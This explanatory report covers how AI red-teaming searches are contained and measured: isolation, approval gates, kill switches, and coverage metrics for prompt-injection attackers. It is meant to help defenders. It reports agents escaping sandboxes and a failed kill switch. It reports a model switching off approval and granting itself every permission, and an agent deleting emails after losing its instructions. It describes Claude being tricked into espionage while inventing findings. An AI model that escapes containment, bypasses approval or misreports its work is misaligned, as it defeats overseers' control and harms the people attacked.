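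Isolation is rarely complete, because agents need some things from outside. In the environment from which agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI had restricted network access to installing software packages through an internal server, but the agents still got out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes a move to offline environments with several layers of isolation. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these boundaries. The models' findings concerned escapes from virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine a program), new routes to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been separate. Using the strongest models makes sense because the boundary has to hold against agents at least as capable as the ones inside. As with any red teaming, failing to find more gaps doesn't prove that there are none.

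Complete isolation also makes some tests less realistic. AISI wanted to know what agents could do under a real attacker's conditions, which include internet access. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that AISI responded by tightening its internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and redesigning its evaluations, while trying to preserve realism.

### Budgets

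The simplest way to limit a search is to cap how much it can do. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing damage, cutting a run from 1,000 attempts to 100 lowers the chance of any damage from about 63% to under 10%. A cap also stops an agent from spending days on a hopeless task.

However, a budget limits only the number of attempts, not how much damage the first one can do. It is also hard to set in advance for an open-ended search, because useful results may come late. Sheth and colleagues cite FunSearch, a DeepMind system that searches for programs, which needed about a million iterations to find a better method for packing items into bins. On AISI's Zero Energy range, a five-hour limit would have cut off even the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs. The network's owner could then have wrongly concluded that the model was unable to take it over.

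### Approval of risky steps

A person can approve or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Nobody can do this for thousands of routine actions, so testers need a way to pick out the risky ones. Sheth and colleagues suggest a hierarchy, in which a monitor that uses little compute screens every action and passes suspicious ones to a more capable supervisor. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 100 of them are risky. A monitor that catches 95% of the risky ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others would send a person 95 + 198 = 293 actions to review. The person would review 97% fewer actions, but five risky ones would go ahead without review.

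Requiring approval limits an agent only if the agent cannot proceed without it. In AISI's simulated test, where the software would run commands with or without approval, GPT-6 Astra often requested the user's permission (81%) but sometimes carried on after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning had identified the messages as automated.

An agent can also lose the instruction to ask for confirmation. Sheth and colleagues describe a user who told OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent, to confirm before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software shortened its record and dropped that instruction. The agent started deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. If the email program itself had required confirmation for each deletion, the lost instruction would not have mattered.

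The agent must not control the approval setting either. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to set up a helper that would run every hour and fix failing tests. The model gave the helper every available permission and turned off approval for individual actions without asking the user first.

### Stopping a run

How much an agent does before it stops depends on how long it takes to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agent. AISI's exercise began on 25 July 2026, and its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff then stopped the runs, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. The agents may have been out of scope for up to three days before that, so faster detection would have helped more than a faster shutdown.

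The decision can take longest when staff are unsure whether an alert is real. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI adopted a rule to halt the process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, by contrast, its on-call staff had let a suspicious run continue. An agent that acts every ten seconds could still take another 180 actions in those 30 minutes.

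A stop mechanism also needs testing before anyone relies on it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed when a research model escaped a restricted training environment in September.

### Containment in a small study

Tava's modest study of attackers that become less varied combined these limits. The targets were copies of an open model, and Tava excluded systems in real use, working malicious code and outside AI services. The computers could connect only to approved addresses, and could reach the sites that supplied datasets only during preparation. A switch could stop the programs at their next checkpoint. Tava kept the attacks, the target's answers and the trained changes to the models private, and worked from numerical summaries.

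The choice of target and the list of connections limited what an attack could affect, while keeping the results private limited who could use them. The three runs generated 110,592 attacks in training, and none of these measures reduced their number or strength. Privacy also has a scientific drawback, because outsiders can't read the attacks to check whether they really became more alike.

The switch would be too slow for an agent on a live network, because the program keeps running until it reaches a checkpoint. The switch was reasonable here because the attacker only wrote text for a model that could not act on it.

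Tava also fixed three conditions in advance that would end a run automatically:

- More than 20% of attacks were invalid in each of the last three training attempts.
- The attacker had once succeeded on at least half of the test requests, counting the best of eight tries, but had managed no more than 10% at each of the last four checkpoints.
- Each of the last six training attempts had given the attacker too little to learn from.

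None of these occurred, and Tava ended the experiment after 12 rounds, partly because of cost. All three conditions are signs of a broken experiment. An attacker that grew steadily more dangerous would not have met any of them, so the study's safety depended on its isolation.

### OpenAI's measures of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out limits for a model at three stages. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox. When employees start using it, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, the protections must cover misuse by customers as well as misbehaviour by the model.

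A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes OpenAI's safeguards for the research stage. Models train without an internet connection, and the job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take three or four more actions in that time.

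These limits matter most during research, when a model may not have finished its safety training and OpenAI often tests it with safeguards off. The company puts less weight on these limits for released models. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model's own alignment as the main way to avoid harm, with no substitute, and monitoring as an additional layer. That may be realistic for a product that millions of people connect to their own files and accounts, because nobody can isolate the model's environment there. Security testers usually can isolate it, so they have less reason to depend on the model's alignment.

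OpenAI has described the controls but has published little evidence of how well they work together. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says each training run should ideally have a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that its risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make such arguments as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power.

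### Constrained exploration

The limits so far apply to whole systems or whole runs. *Constrained exploration* judges each candidate separately. Sheth and colleagues propose it for open-ended AI, borrowing from research on safe exploration. In a simple version, the search accepts a candidate x only if

N(x) ≥ ν and R(x) ≤ ε,

where N(x) measures how much x differs from earlier attempts, R(x) is the harm that the tester expects from it, and ν and ε are thresholds that the tester chooses. The rule limits what the search tries only if the tester applies it before running a candidate.

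Suppose an agent is testing a practice server and must avoid crashing a service. The tester requires each attempt to have a novelty of at least 0.3 and a risk of at most 5%, and estimates that risk from the share of similar past attempts that caused a crash.

| Candidate | Novelty | Crashes in similar attempts | Estimated risk | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5 of 1,000 | 0.5% | 1% |
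| B | 0.4 | 4 of 400 | 1% | 2.3% |
| C | 0.8 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% |
| D | 0.6 | 10 of 50 | 20% | 32% |

With the ordinary estimate, the search rejects A as too familiar and D as too risky, and runs B and C. C seems the best of the four because it is the most novel and no similar attempt has caused a crash, but the tester has seen only ten such attempts. The cautious estimate is the highest true risk that would still produce so few crashes at least 5% of the time, and for C it is 26%. A tester who applies the 5% risk limit to the cautious estimate will run only B.

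The risk of a novel attack is inherently hard to judge because the search has tried little that resembles it, leaving testers with little evidence. A lenient rule therefore allows the attacks whose danger testers understand least, while a cautious rule tends to reject the unusual attacks that an open-ended search is supposed to find.

One response is to start with attempts known to be safe and expand outwards. The search cautiously estimates the risk of similar candidates and runs those below the threshold. Each harmless result reduces the uncertainty about nearby candidates, so the permitted region grows. Sheth and colleagues mention statistical methods of this kind, and suggest that AI models could judge novelty and risk where nobody can write a formal rule.

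Gradual expansion assumes that similar attempts have similar consequences. This is plausible for a robot arm that moves one centimetre further than before, but much less so for commands, where a single word can determine whether a program lists files or deletes them. A judge model may recognise that word, but the method is weakest for actions whose effects nobody has seen.

Sheth and colleagues also give a formula for how a safety check can go out of date. If Rₜ is the risk as estimated at time t, the check fails when there is an artifact at a later time t′ and another at a still later time T for which

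Rₜ(artifact at t′) ≤ ε, but Rₜ(artifact at T) > ε.

One acceptable artifact doesn't guarantee that the next will be acceptable, which is a good reason not to test an evolving system only once. But a search that checks every candidate would catch the case in the formula, because the later artifact's estimated risk is above the threshold. C in the example is harder to catch, because its estimated risk is low and may be wrong.

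### Novelty and complexity budgets

A tester can instead limit how quickly the attacks change. Sheth and colleagues propose budgets for novelty or complexity, which cap how much one artifact can differ from the last or how complicated artifacts can become, so that human reviewers can keep up. For example, a tester might let an agent change only one step of a working attack at a time. If the new version causes trouble, the tester will know which change caused it.

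A novelty budget limits how much each attempt can differ from the last, but not how far the search can go overall. If the limit is 0.2 on some scale, ten attempts can still cover a distance of 2. To limit the overall distance, the tester has to measure each attempt against a fixed set of safe examples instead of the previous attempt. The search then stays near those examples and misses any weakness further away.

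### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended AI faces an "impossible triangle" of speed, novelty and safety. Speed is the rate at which a system produces new artifacts, novelty is how original they are, and safety is how well the system keeps to its constraints and avoids harm. They state the claim in a weaker form, that a system cannot maximise all three at once, and in a much stronger one, that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third".

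The weaker claim is plausible. Suppose a reviewer can check 60 attempts an hour and a search produces 600. The tester can slow the search to 60, leave 540 attempts an hour unchecked, or restrict the search to variations so familiar that they need no checking. These choices sacrifice speed, oversight and novelty respectively. But the conflict comes from the shortage of reviewers. With ten times as many, the tester could keep the speed and novelty and still check everything, so spending more money can avoid the trade-off. OpenAI appears to be taking this approach, since eWeek describes its new containment as a substantial overhead on training.

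Sheth and colleagues assert the stronger claim without proving it or measuring the three quantities in any system. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch. Its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This is consistent with a trade-off, but neglect could explain it equally well. Nobody compared the registry with one that grew more slowly, or with one that grew as fast and checked its submissions.

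The trade-off may not always be necessary. It applies only to a system that already makes the best use of its resources, and many don't. AISI cut out-of-scope attacks from 12% to 0.4% by changing the instructions. It did not report whether the agents also became slower or less inventive, so this doesn't prove that the trade-off can be avoided, but the change didn't obviously require either. Isolation can also help. A search that writes trivia questions for an offline model can be fast and keep producing surprising questions indefinitely without endangering anybody.

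The triangle is more convincing for agents on live systems, where an unfamiliar action may do harm before anyone can assess it and every check takes time. Even there, researchers still need to measure the size of the trade-off for each test. Sheth and colleagues advise deciding on the balance openly at the design stage, since a research team that doesn't is likely to favour speed or novelty by default.

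## Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of a defined space of possible failures or attacks that a test has reached:

coverage = kinds reached / kinds that exist.

Coverage is the number of kinds of attack the system found divided by the total number of kinds. A tester can count the kinds found in the results. The total is harder to establish, because somebody has to decide what counts as a kind, and often nobody knows how many exist.

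Suppose two attacker models each make 1,000 attempts against the same target and succeed 90 times. The tester sorts the successes into 100 categories. Both attackers have an attack success rate of 9%, but the first attacker's successes cover 12 categories and the second's cover 60. At least 48 categories contain failures that the first attacker missed, and an owner who used only the first attacker would not know to fix them.

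Diversity is how much the attacks differ from one another, so unlike coverage, it needs no denominator. If the first attacker's 12 categories range from chemistry to tax law, while the second's 60 are all branches of medieval history, the first attacker's questions could be more diverse even though they cover fewer categories.

Coverage matters for security because one working approach is enough to break a target. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, express this as an inequality. Let R(c) be the share of scenarios in which a target withstands the best attacks of class c. A test that tries only some of the classes can measure only the weakest of those, and

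lowest R(c) among the classes tested ≥ lowest R(c) among all classes.

A test overstates the target's robustness unless it includes the class of attack the target resists least. In a Google DeepMind test, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker had to use one specific technique. In tests of ASPIRE, a system for testing agents, a version that only exploited what had already worked succeeded more often than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while the explorer found 81.

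### Cells and taxonomy entries

The easiest measure to compute is the share of an archive's cells that a search has filled. As the archives described earlier show, a filled cell may hold a near copy of its neighbour or a prompt that got a harmless response, and an archive has no cell for anything its designer left out.

A cell's label can also be wrong if it records what the attacker model was asked to write. Damianakis and Psounis checked this for their own system, AutoPI, by labelling its successful attacks afterwards from the text alone. Only 73% contained the specific technique the attacker had been told to use, and 85% contained a technique from the same broad class.

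A second measure is the share of a taxonomy's entries with at least one successful attack. It ignores harmless attempts and can be used to compare attackers if they all use the same taxonomy. But the result depends heavily on how finely the taxonomy divides attacks. AutoPI uses a taxonomy called PIATLAS, which has 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In its main test, AutoPI's successful attacks covered all 6 classes, 31 techniques (91%) and 78 sub-techniques (59%).

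Nobody knows whether the other 54 sub-techniques could have worked against that target. If some of them could not, full coverage was impossible. The measure also counts a technique that worked once the same as one that worked 400 times.

### Distances between attacks

Researchers often measure diversity with embeddings. For n successful attacks with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the mean distance is

D = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)),

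where the sum runs over every pair of attacks and cos is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Two attacks with the same embedding have a distance of 0. (Attack Diversity Retention, Tava's measure of narrowing, compares averages of this kind before and after training.)

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *OpenRT* and interpret a higher score as broader coverage of a model's vulnerabilities, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean broader coverage. Suppose an attacker's 90 successes are just two texts, each repeated 45 times, at a distance of 0.8 from each other. The mean distance is about 0.40. Another attacker with 90 different texts, each 0.4 away from every other, also scores about 0.40.

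The Vendi score, which AutoPI also reports, distinguishes these two cases. It estimates the effective number of distinct attacks in a set, and is about 2 for the first attacker and 12 for the second. Neither measure compares the attacks found with all possible attacks, so neither can show how much is missing. Both also depend on which differences the embedding model captures, and trivial edits can increase the distances.

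The choice of reference point also affects the measurement. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports a general diversity score separately from each prompt's distance to the prompt it started from. A set of attacks could score well on distance but poorly on diversity if they all moved far from their starting prompts and ended up similar to one another.

Another approach is to list the techniques in each attack and compare the lists. For two sets of techniques A and B, the Jaccard distance is

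J = 1 − (techniques in both) / (techniques in either).

If one trivia question combines a false premise with an obscure topic, and another combines a false premise with a long preamble, they share one of three techniques, so J is 0.67. Rewording a question doesn't change J, which is an advantage over embeddings. But J tends to be higher when each attack uses few techniques. An attacker that uses ten techniques equally often, one per attack, has a mean J of about 0.9. An attacker that uses the same three techniques in every attack, plus two others from a pool of 27, uses three times as many techniques in total, but its mean J can't exceed 0.57.

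### Code coverage

In fuzzing, coverage usually means the share of a program's lines or branches that the test inputs have run. A program has a definite number of lines, which makes this measure look more objective than a taxonomy, but some lines may be impossible to reach with any input. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) notes that, for real programs, analysing the code cannot settle which lines are unreachable, so a fuzzer that has run 60% of the code may have a lot left to do or may have finished.

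A test can also run a line without checking what it does, and many faults, like the shop's twice-accepted voucher, never cause a crash. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) recommends planting small artificial faults, called mutants, and counting how many the tests fail to detect. That count can rank programs by how many real defects probably remain, but it doesn't give the number of defects.

### AutoPI's comparison of attackers

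AutoPI tests whether AI agents resist indirect prompt injection. In each scenario, it first tries a standard attack from the benchmark. It then writes one attack for every sub-technique in PIATLAS and revises those that fail, using feedback from a judge model. To save money, it moves on to the next scenario after its first success.

Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other recent attackers on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, using 949 scenarios and the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The table includes a second version of AutoPI that skips the taxonomy and only revises the standard attack. The success rates come from runs with equal amounts of computing, including any training, while the technique counts come from longer runs.

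| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 | Average techniques in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 | 22.9 |
| AutoPI, standard attack only | 68.2% | 20 | 14.9 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 20.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 | 16.5 |
| AutoDojo | – | 21 | 18.9 |

AutoDojo has no overall success rate because it doesn't support the hardest group of scenarios. Climbing the Hill, trained with reinforcement learning, broke almost twice as many scenarios as the full version of AutoPI but used ten fewer techniques. One technique appeared in more than 99% of its successes. The mean Jaccard distance between its successes was 0.33, compared with 0.75 for AutoPI, partly because AutoPI's attacks combine fewer techniques.

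The comparison could be circular, since AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list used to measure its coverage, and the same two researchers created both AutoPI and PIATLAS. To reduce this risk, they labelled each attack from its text alone, with no information about which system had written it or which technique it was meant to use. They labelled each text with three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 and counted a technique if it appeared in at least two of the results.

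They also compared the attackers at equal sample size, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to include a rare technique. They drew 98 successes at random from each attacker, counted the techniques, and averaged over many draws. AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to 2.5. But about a quarter of AutoPI's successes came from the standard attack, so they used the same text with different goals. Among scenarios that the standard attack did not break, AutoPI averaged 26.0 techniques in 132 successes and PIMiner averaged 20.8.

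The third check used embeddings and ignored the taxonomy. The researchers first removed each attack's goal from the text, to compare how the attacks worked rather than what they asked for. With one embedding model, AutoPI's mean distance was 0.47, PIMiner's 0.45 and Climbing the Hill's 0.32. With another, PIMiner led with 0.53, and AutoPI and Climbing the Hill were between 0.48 and 0.50. But on scenarios that the standard attack had not broken, AutoPI led with both models. The checks give good support to the claim that AutoPI uses more techniques, but only mixed support to the claim that its attacks are more varied overall.

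Labelling errors add some uncertainty. By one researcher's judgement, about 11% of the sub-techniques that a single call reported were wrong, and the call missed 13% of those present. One success is enough to cover a technique, so a few wrong labels can raise the count. Claude's safety filter also blocked some of the texts, which removed 62 of PIMiner's broken scenarios and 41 of Climbing the Hill's from the main comparison. This may have slightly lowered their coverage.

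The percentages for Claude Haiku 5.5, the most resistant target, are based on small counts and need careful reading. AutoPI's reported advantage is 20% to 50% in success rate and 25% to 400% in classes covered. It broke 6 of 97 scenarios and covered 5 classes, while the others broke 4 or 5 scenarios and covered 1 to 4 classes. The standard attack alone broke 4 scenarios and covered 3 classes, so AutoPI's lead over it depends on two additional successes.

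On a smaller benchmark, IPI Arena, the order was reversed. Samples of eight successes contained 16.9 techniques on average for PIMiner and 8.8 for AutoPI, because each of PIMiner's attacks combined about five techniques. PIMiner also led on AgentDojo in samples of eight, and AutoPI took the lead only from about 60 successes. A comparison at equal sample size can therefore favour different attackers depending on the size the researchers choose.

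Damianakis and Psounis recommend coverage partly because developers use successful attacks to train more resistant models. They have not yet trained a model on AutoPI's attacks to see whether the wider coverage helps.

### How coverage grows

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions and memories between sessions. It measures coverage as the share of the 108 possible pairs of nine kinds of harm and twelve attack strategies. One setting tests whether an attack can plant harmful instructions in the assistant's stored files. The other starts with those instructions already in the files and tests whether the assistant acts on them.

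Within the first 500 successful attacks, AutoRedClaw had covered every kind of harm and every strategy. It had covered more than 95 pairs of harm and strategy when the instructions were already in place, but only a little over 65, or about 60%, when it had to plant them. Pair coverage kept growing as the system generated more attacks, so a coverage figure should be reported with its sample size, just as a success rate should be reported with the number of tries.

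If 500 successes were spread across the 108 pairs at random, with each pair equally likely, they would reach about 107 of them. AutoRedClaw's successes were evidently much more concentrated, perhaps because some pairs rarely work. The researchers also found that a generator without steering keeps reusing a few familiar pairs. AutoRedClaw counteracts this by regularly counting its successes for each combination and instructing the generator to favour the neglected ones. The coverage curves come only from the system with this steering, so they don't show how much it helped. They also rely on labels that AutoRedClaw assigns before it writes each attack, and AutoPI's check suggests that such labels may often be inaccurate.

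### Estimating what remains

A tester without a complete list of failures can still estimate how much is missing. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared fuzzing to a biologist's survey of insects in a rainforest. The biologist catches some species many times, some only once and many not at all. Böhme's main hypothesis is that the rare species already caught provide almost all the available information about the undiscovered ones.

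The simplest estimate of this kind goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once in n tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new type is about

U = f₁/n.

Suppose 1,000 independent tests reveal 30 types of failure, 12 of which appear exactly once. By the Good-Turing estimate, the next test has about a 1.2% chance (12/1,000) of revealing a new type, so the tester can expect to need about 83 more tests to find one.

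This does not mean that the tests have found 98.8% of all failure types. It means that about 98.8% of further tests would show nothing new. To estimate the number of types, Böhme uses a formula from ecology called Chao1:

total ≈ S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number of types found and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If four types appeared twice, the estimated total is 30 + 18 = 48, and the tests have found only about 63% of them. The 18 missing types are so rare that together they would appear in just 1.2% of tests. That may be reassuring about ordinary users, but an attacker can go looking for them.

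Böhme applied both formulas to a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, an image library. The "species" were the different paths that inputs took through the program.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

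The estimated chance of a discovery was far steadier than the time since the last discovery, which fuzzers normally display. That time fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, even though discoveries had become much rarer. The estimated total number of paths was less steady, with the figures implying about 6,400 after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, exceeding the second estimate.

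The fuzzer never crashed the library. A crash would have counted as a new species, so U is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) gives this as a general rule for campaigns that expose no errors. After 24 hours the limit was below one in a million per input, but the fuzzer was trying more than five million inputs an hour. The limit also applies only to inputs this fuzzer could generate and faults its checks could detect.

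Small samples make the estimates unstable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers the same question 15 times with six different meanings, three of which appear once. The estimated chance of a new meaning is 3/15, or 20%, but one more rare answer would raise it to 27% and one fewer would lower it to 13%. The paper's correction moves the estimate towards 50% when rare observations make up much of the evidence.

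Larger samples help slowly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, for N independent samples, the Good-Turing estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true value with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is 16 percentage points. The guarantee covers the worst case and the actual error is usually much smaller, but a tester who wants to guarantee an error of at most one point needs about 260,000 tests.

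### Searches that adapt

These estimates assume that every test is an independent draw from the same distribution, but adaptive search violates this assumption by design. Suppose that, after the 1,000 tests above, the attacker runs another 1,000 on variations of the 12 rare failures and triggers each one again. No failure type now has a count of one, so the Good-Turing estimate drops to zero, even though the attacker has not searched anywhere new.

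Grey-box fuzzers have a similar problem, because they build on inputs that reached new code. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the chance of finding a particular error increases during a campaign, so an early estimate can be too low. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites evidence that existing approaches significantly underestimated the remaining risk. In Böhme's earlier study, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the library's statements after ten minutes, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had meanwhile found a productive direction.

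The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high. When an input enters a new function, it may run 20 new lines at once, and an estimate that treats the lines as separate discoveries overstates the chance of finding anything new. Lee and Böhme propose an estimator that accounts for these dependencies in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. Its median error was one-fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who stopped once the estimated risk fell below a set threshold would waste seven times as much time with Good-Turing as with the new estimator.

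Researchers have proposed several remedies for the effect of adaptation. Böhme and his co-authors introduced two new classes of estimator for it in 2021. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues try to predict when discoveries will become too rare to justify continuing, for example fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. They reorganise the records of an adaptive campaign to resemble those of a non-adaptive one, and then extrapolate. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that the bias is smallest when the number of species seen once equals the number seen twice. Böhme's run had not reached that point after 24 hours, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice.

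All these methods are for fuzzers, which can try millions of inputs. An attacker model usually makes far fewer attempts, and training may change the model between attempts. A simpler precaution is to run a separate set of tests from a fixed distribution alongside the adaptive search and compute the Good-Turing estimate from those tests alone. The adaptive search would still find most of the failures.

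### Forecasting rare failures

Good-Turing estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. A developer may instead worry about a known kind of failure that has not occurred in testing but might occur once millions of people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how close each test query comes to causing such a failure using its elicitation probability p, the share of responses that would show the failure if the model answered the query many times.

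They found that the highest elicitation probability among n queries grows in a regular way. If

ψ = −log(−log p),

then ψ for the most effective query rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries makes a chatbot name the wrong capital of Australia 0.1% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 does so 1% of the time. Extending the line gives about 5% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 13% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test.

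They tested this on Anthropic models from 2024 by measuring how likely the models were to give specific pieces of dangerous information. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, while forecasts across all the sample sizes they tried were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, since the true value for a forecast of 1% could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

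Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, since small risks add up even if no single query is dangerous. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does a similar calculation for the most dangerous queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a risk no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

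1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

Both methods assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after seeing the model's answers, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. A widely used model may receive billions of queries. Their method is therefore better suited to predicting what will come up in ordinary use than what a determined attacker will find.

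### When a test finds nothing

If 1,000 independent tests find no failures, the Good-Turing estimate for new types of failure is zero, but the target could still fail. A target that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3% for inputs drawn in the same way and checked by the same judge. At that rate, a million uses could produce 3,000 failures.

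The limit is much weaker for any single category. If the tester divided the 1,000 tests equally among 100 categories, each received ten. As with the ten crash-free attempts on the practice server, ten tests can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. Counting a category as covered after one attempt hides this uncertainty. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) addresses a similar problem in machine learning by setting a minimum number of observations for each situation and estimating how much of a system's future use will involve situations with fewer.

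A clean result is even weaker evidence about attacks the tester did not try. AutoPI's search was the broadest in its comparison, but three techniques that never worked for it did work for at least one other attacker. AutoPI may not have tried them in scenarios where an earlier technique succeeded.

When Damianakis and Psounis reused AgentDojo's standard attack on IPI Arena, it broke none of the 41 scenarios. The same calculation as before would put its success rate on similar scenarios below about 7%. Against the same model, AutoPI's full search broke 14 of those 41 scenarios and PIMiner broke 16. The 7% limit was reasonable for the standard attack, but an owner who applied it to attacks in general would have greatly underestimated how often they succeed.

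## Use of the same techniques by attackers

AutoPI's full search broke scenarios that the standard attack could not. An agent's owner could use that knowledge to repair the agent, and an attacker could use it to break in, which security researchers call *dual use*. A search works the same way whoever runs it. It makes an attempt, observes the target and uses the result to choose the next attempt.

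The differences between a tester and an attacker lie outside the search. The tester has the owner's permission and must keep to the systems the owner has named, while the attacker can pick any system on the internet and move on if the first one is too difficult. The tester also reports findings to someone who can act on them. If a search finds that an online shop accepts the same voucher twice, the owner can fix the fault permanently, but an attacker can exploit it only until somebody notices.

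An AI model usually can't observe these differences. It gets the same request to look for weak passwords whether or not the system's owner has signed a contract, so it often has to rely on what the user says about authorization.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

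People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The attackers mostly used existing open-source testing tools and put their own effort into connecting them to the model.

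The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was taking part in defensive tests. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations.

Claude also made the attackers' work harder by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. For example, it reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. AISI's tests on Zero Energy show that this obstacle has since shrunk.

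Anthropic could see what its own model did, so its account of the methods is fairly strong evidence. Its attribution of the attack to China and its figure of 80% to 90% for the AI's share of the work are harder to assess, because it published neither the logs nor its reasons for naming the group. Anthropic's records would also omit any work the attackers did without Claude, so the AI's true share could be lower.

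### Free testing tools in attackers' hands

The group in Anthropic's report built its own system, but by the second half of 2026 attackers could download one. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers several systems that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. At least two of them, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, began as free tools for penetration testers.

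CyberStrikeAI's GitHub page carried an instruction to use it only on systems the user owned or had explicit authorisation to test. Microsoft has since linked it to a break-in at an internet provider. The attackers queried subscriber records within seven minutes of their first command (Waqas, *Microsoft Links Linux Attack at Internet Provider to CyberStrikeAI*, 2026) and compromised three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers*, 2026). The security company Kaspersky found attackers using the tool against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries, where it helped them move from exploring a network to controlling it.

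ThreatBook, a Chinese security company that had bought CyberStrikeAI in late September, withdrew the open-source version on 26 November 2026, citing its use by attackers. GitHub users had already made more than 1,300 copies of the project. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that independent copies were still available on 30 November.

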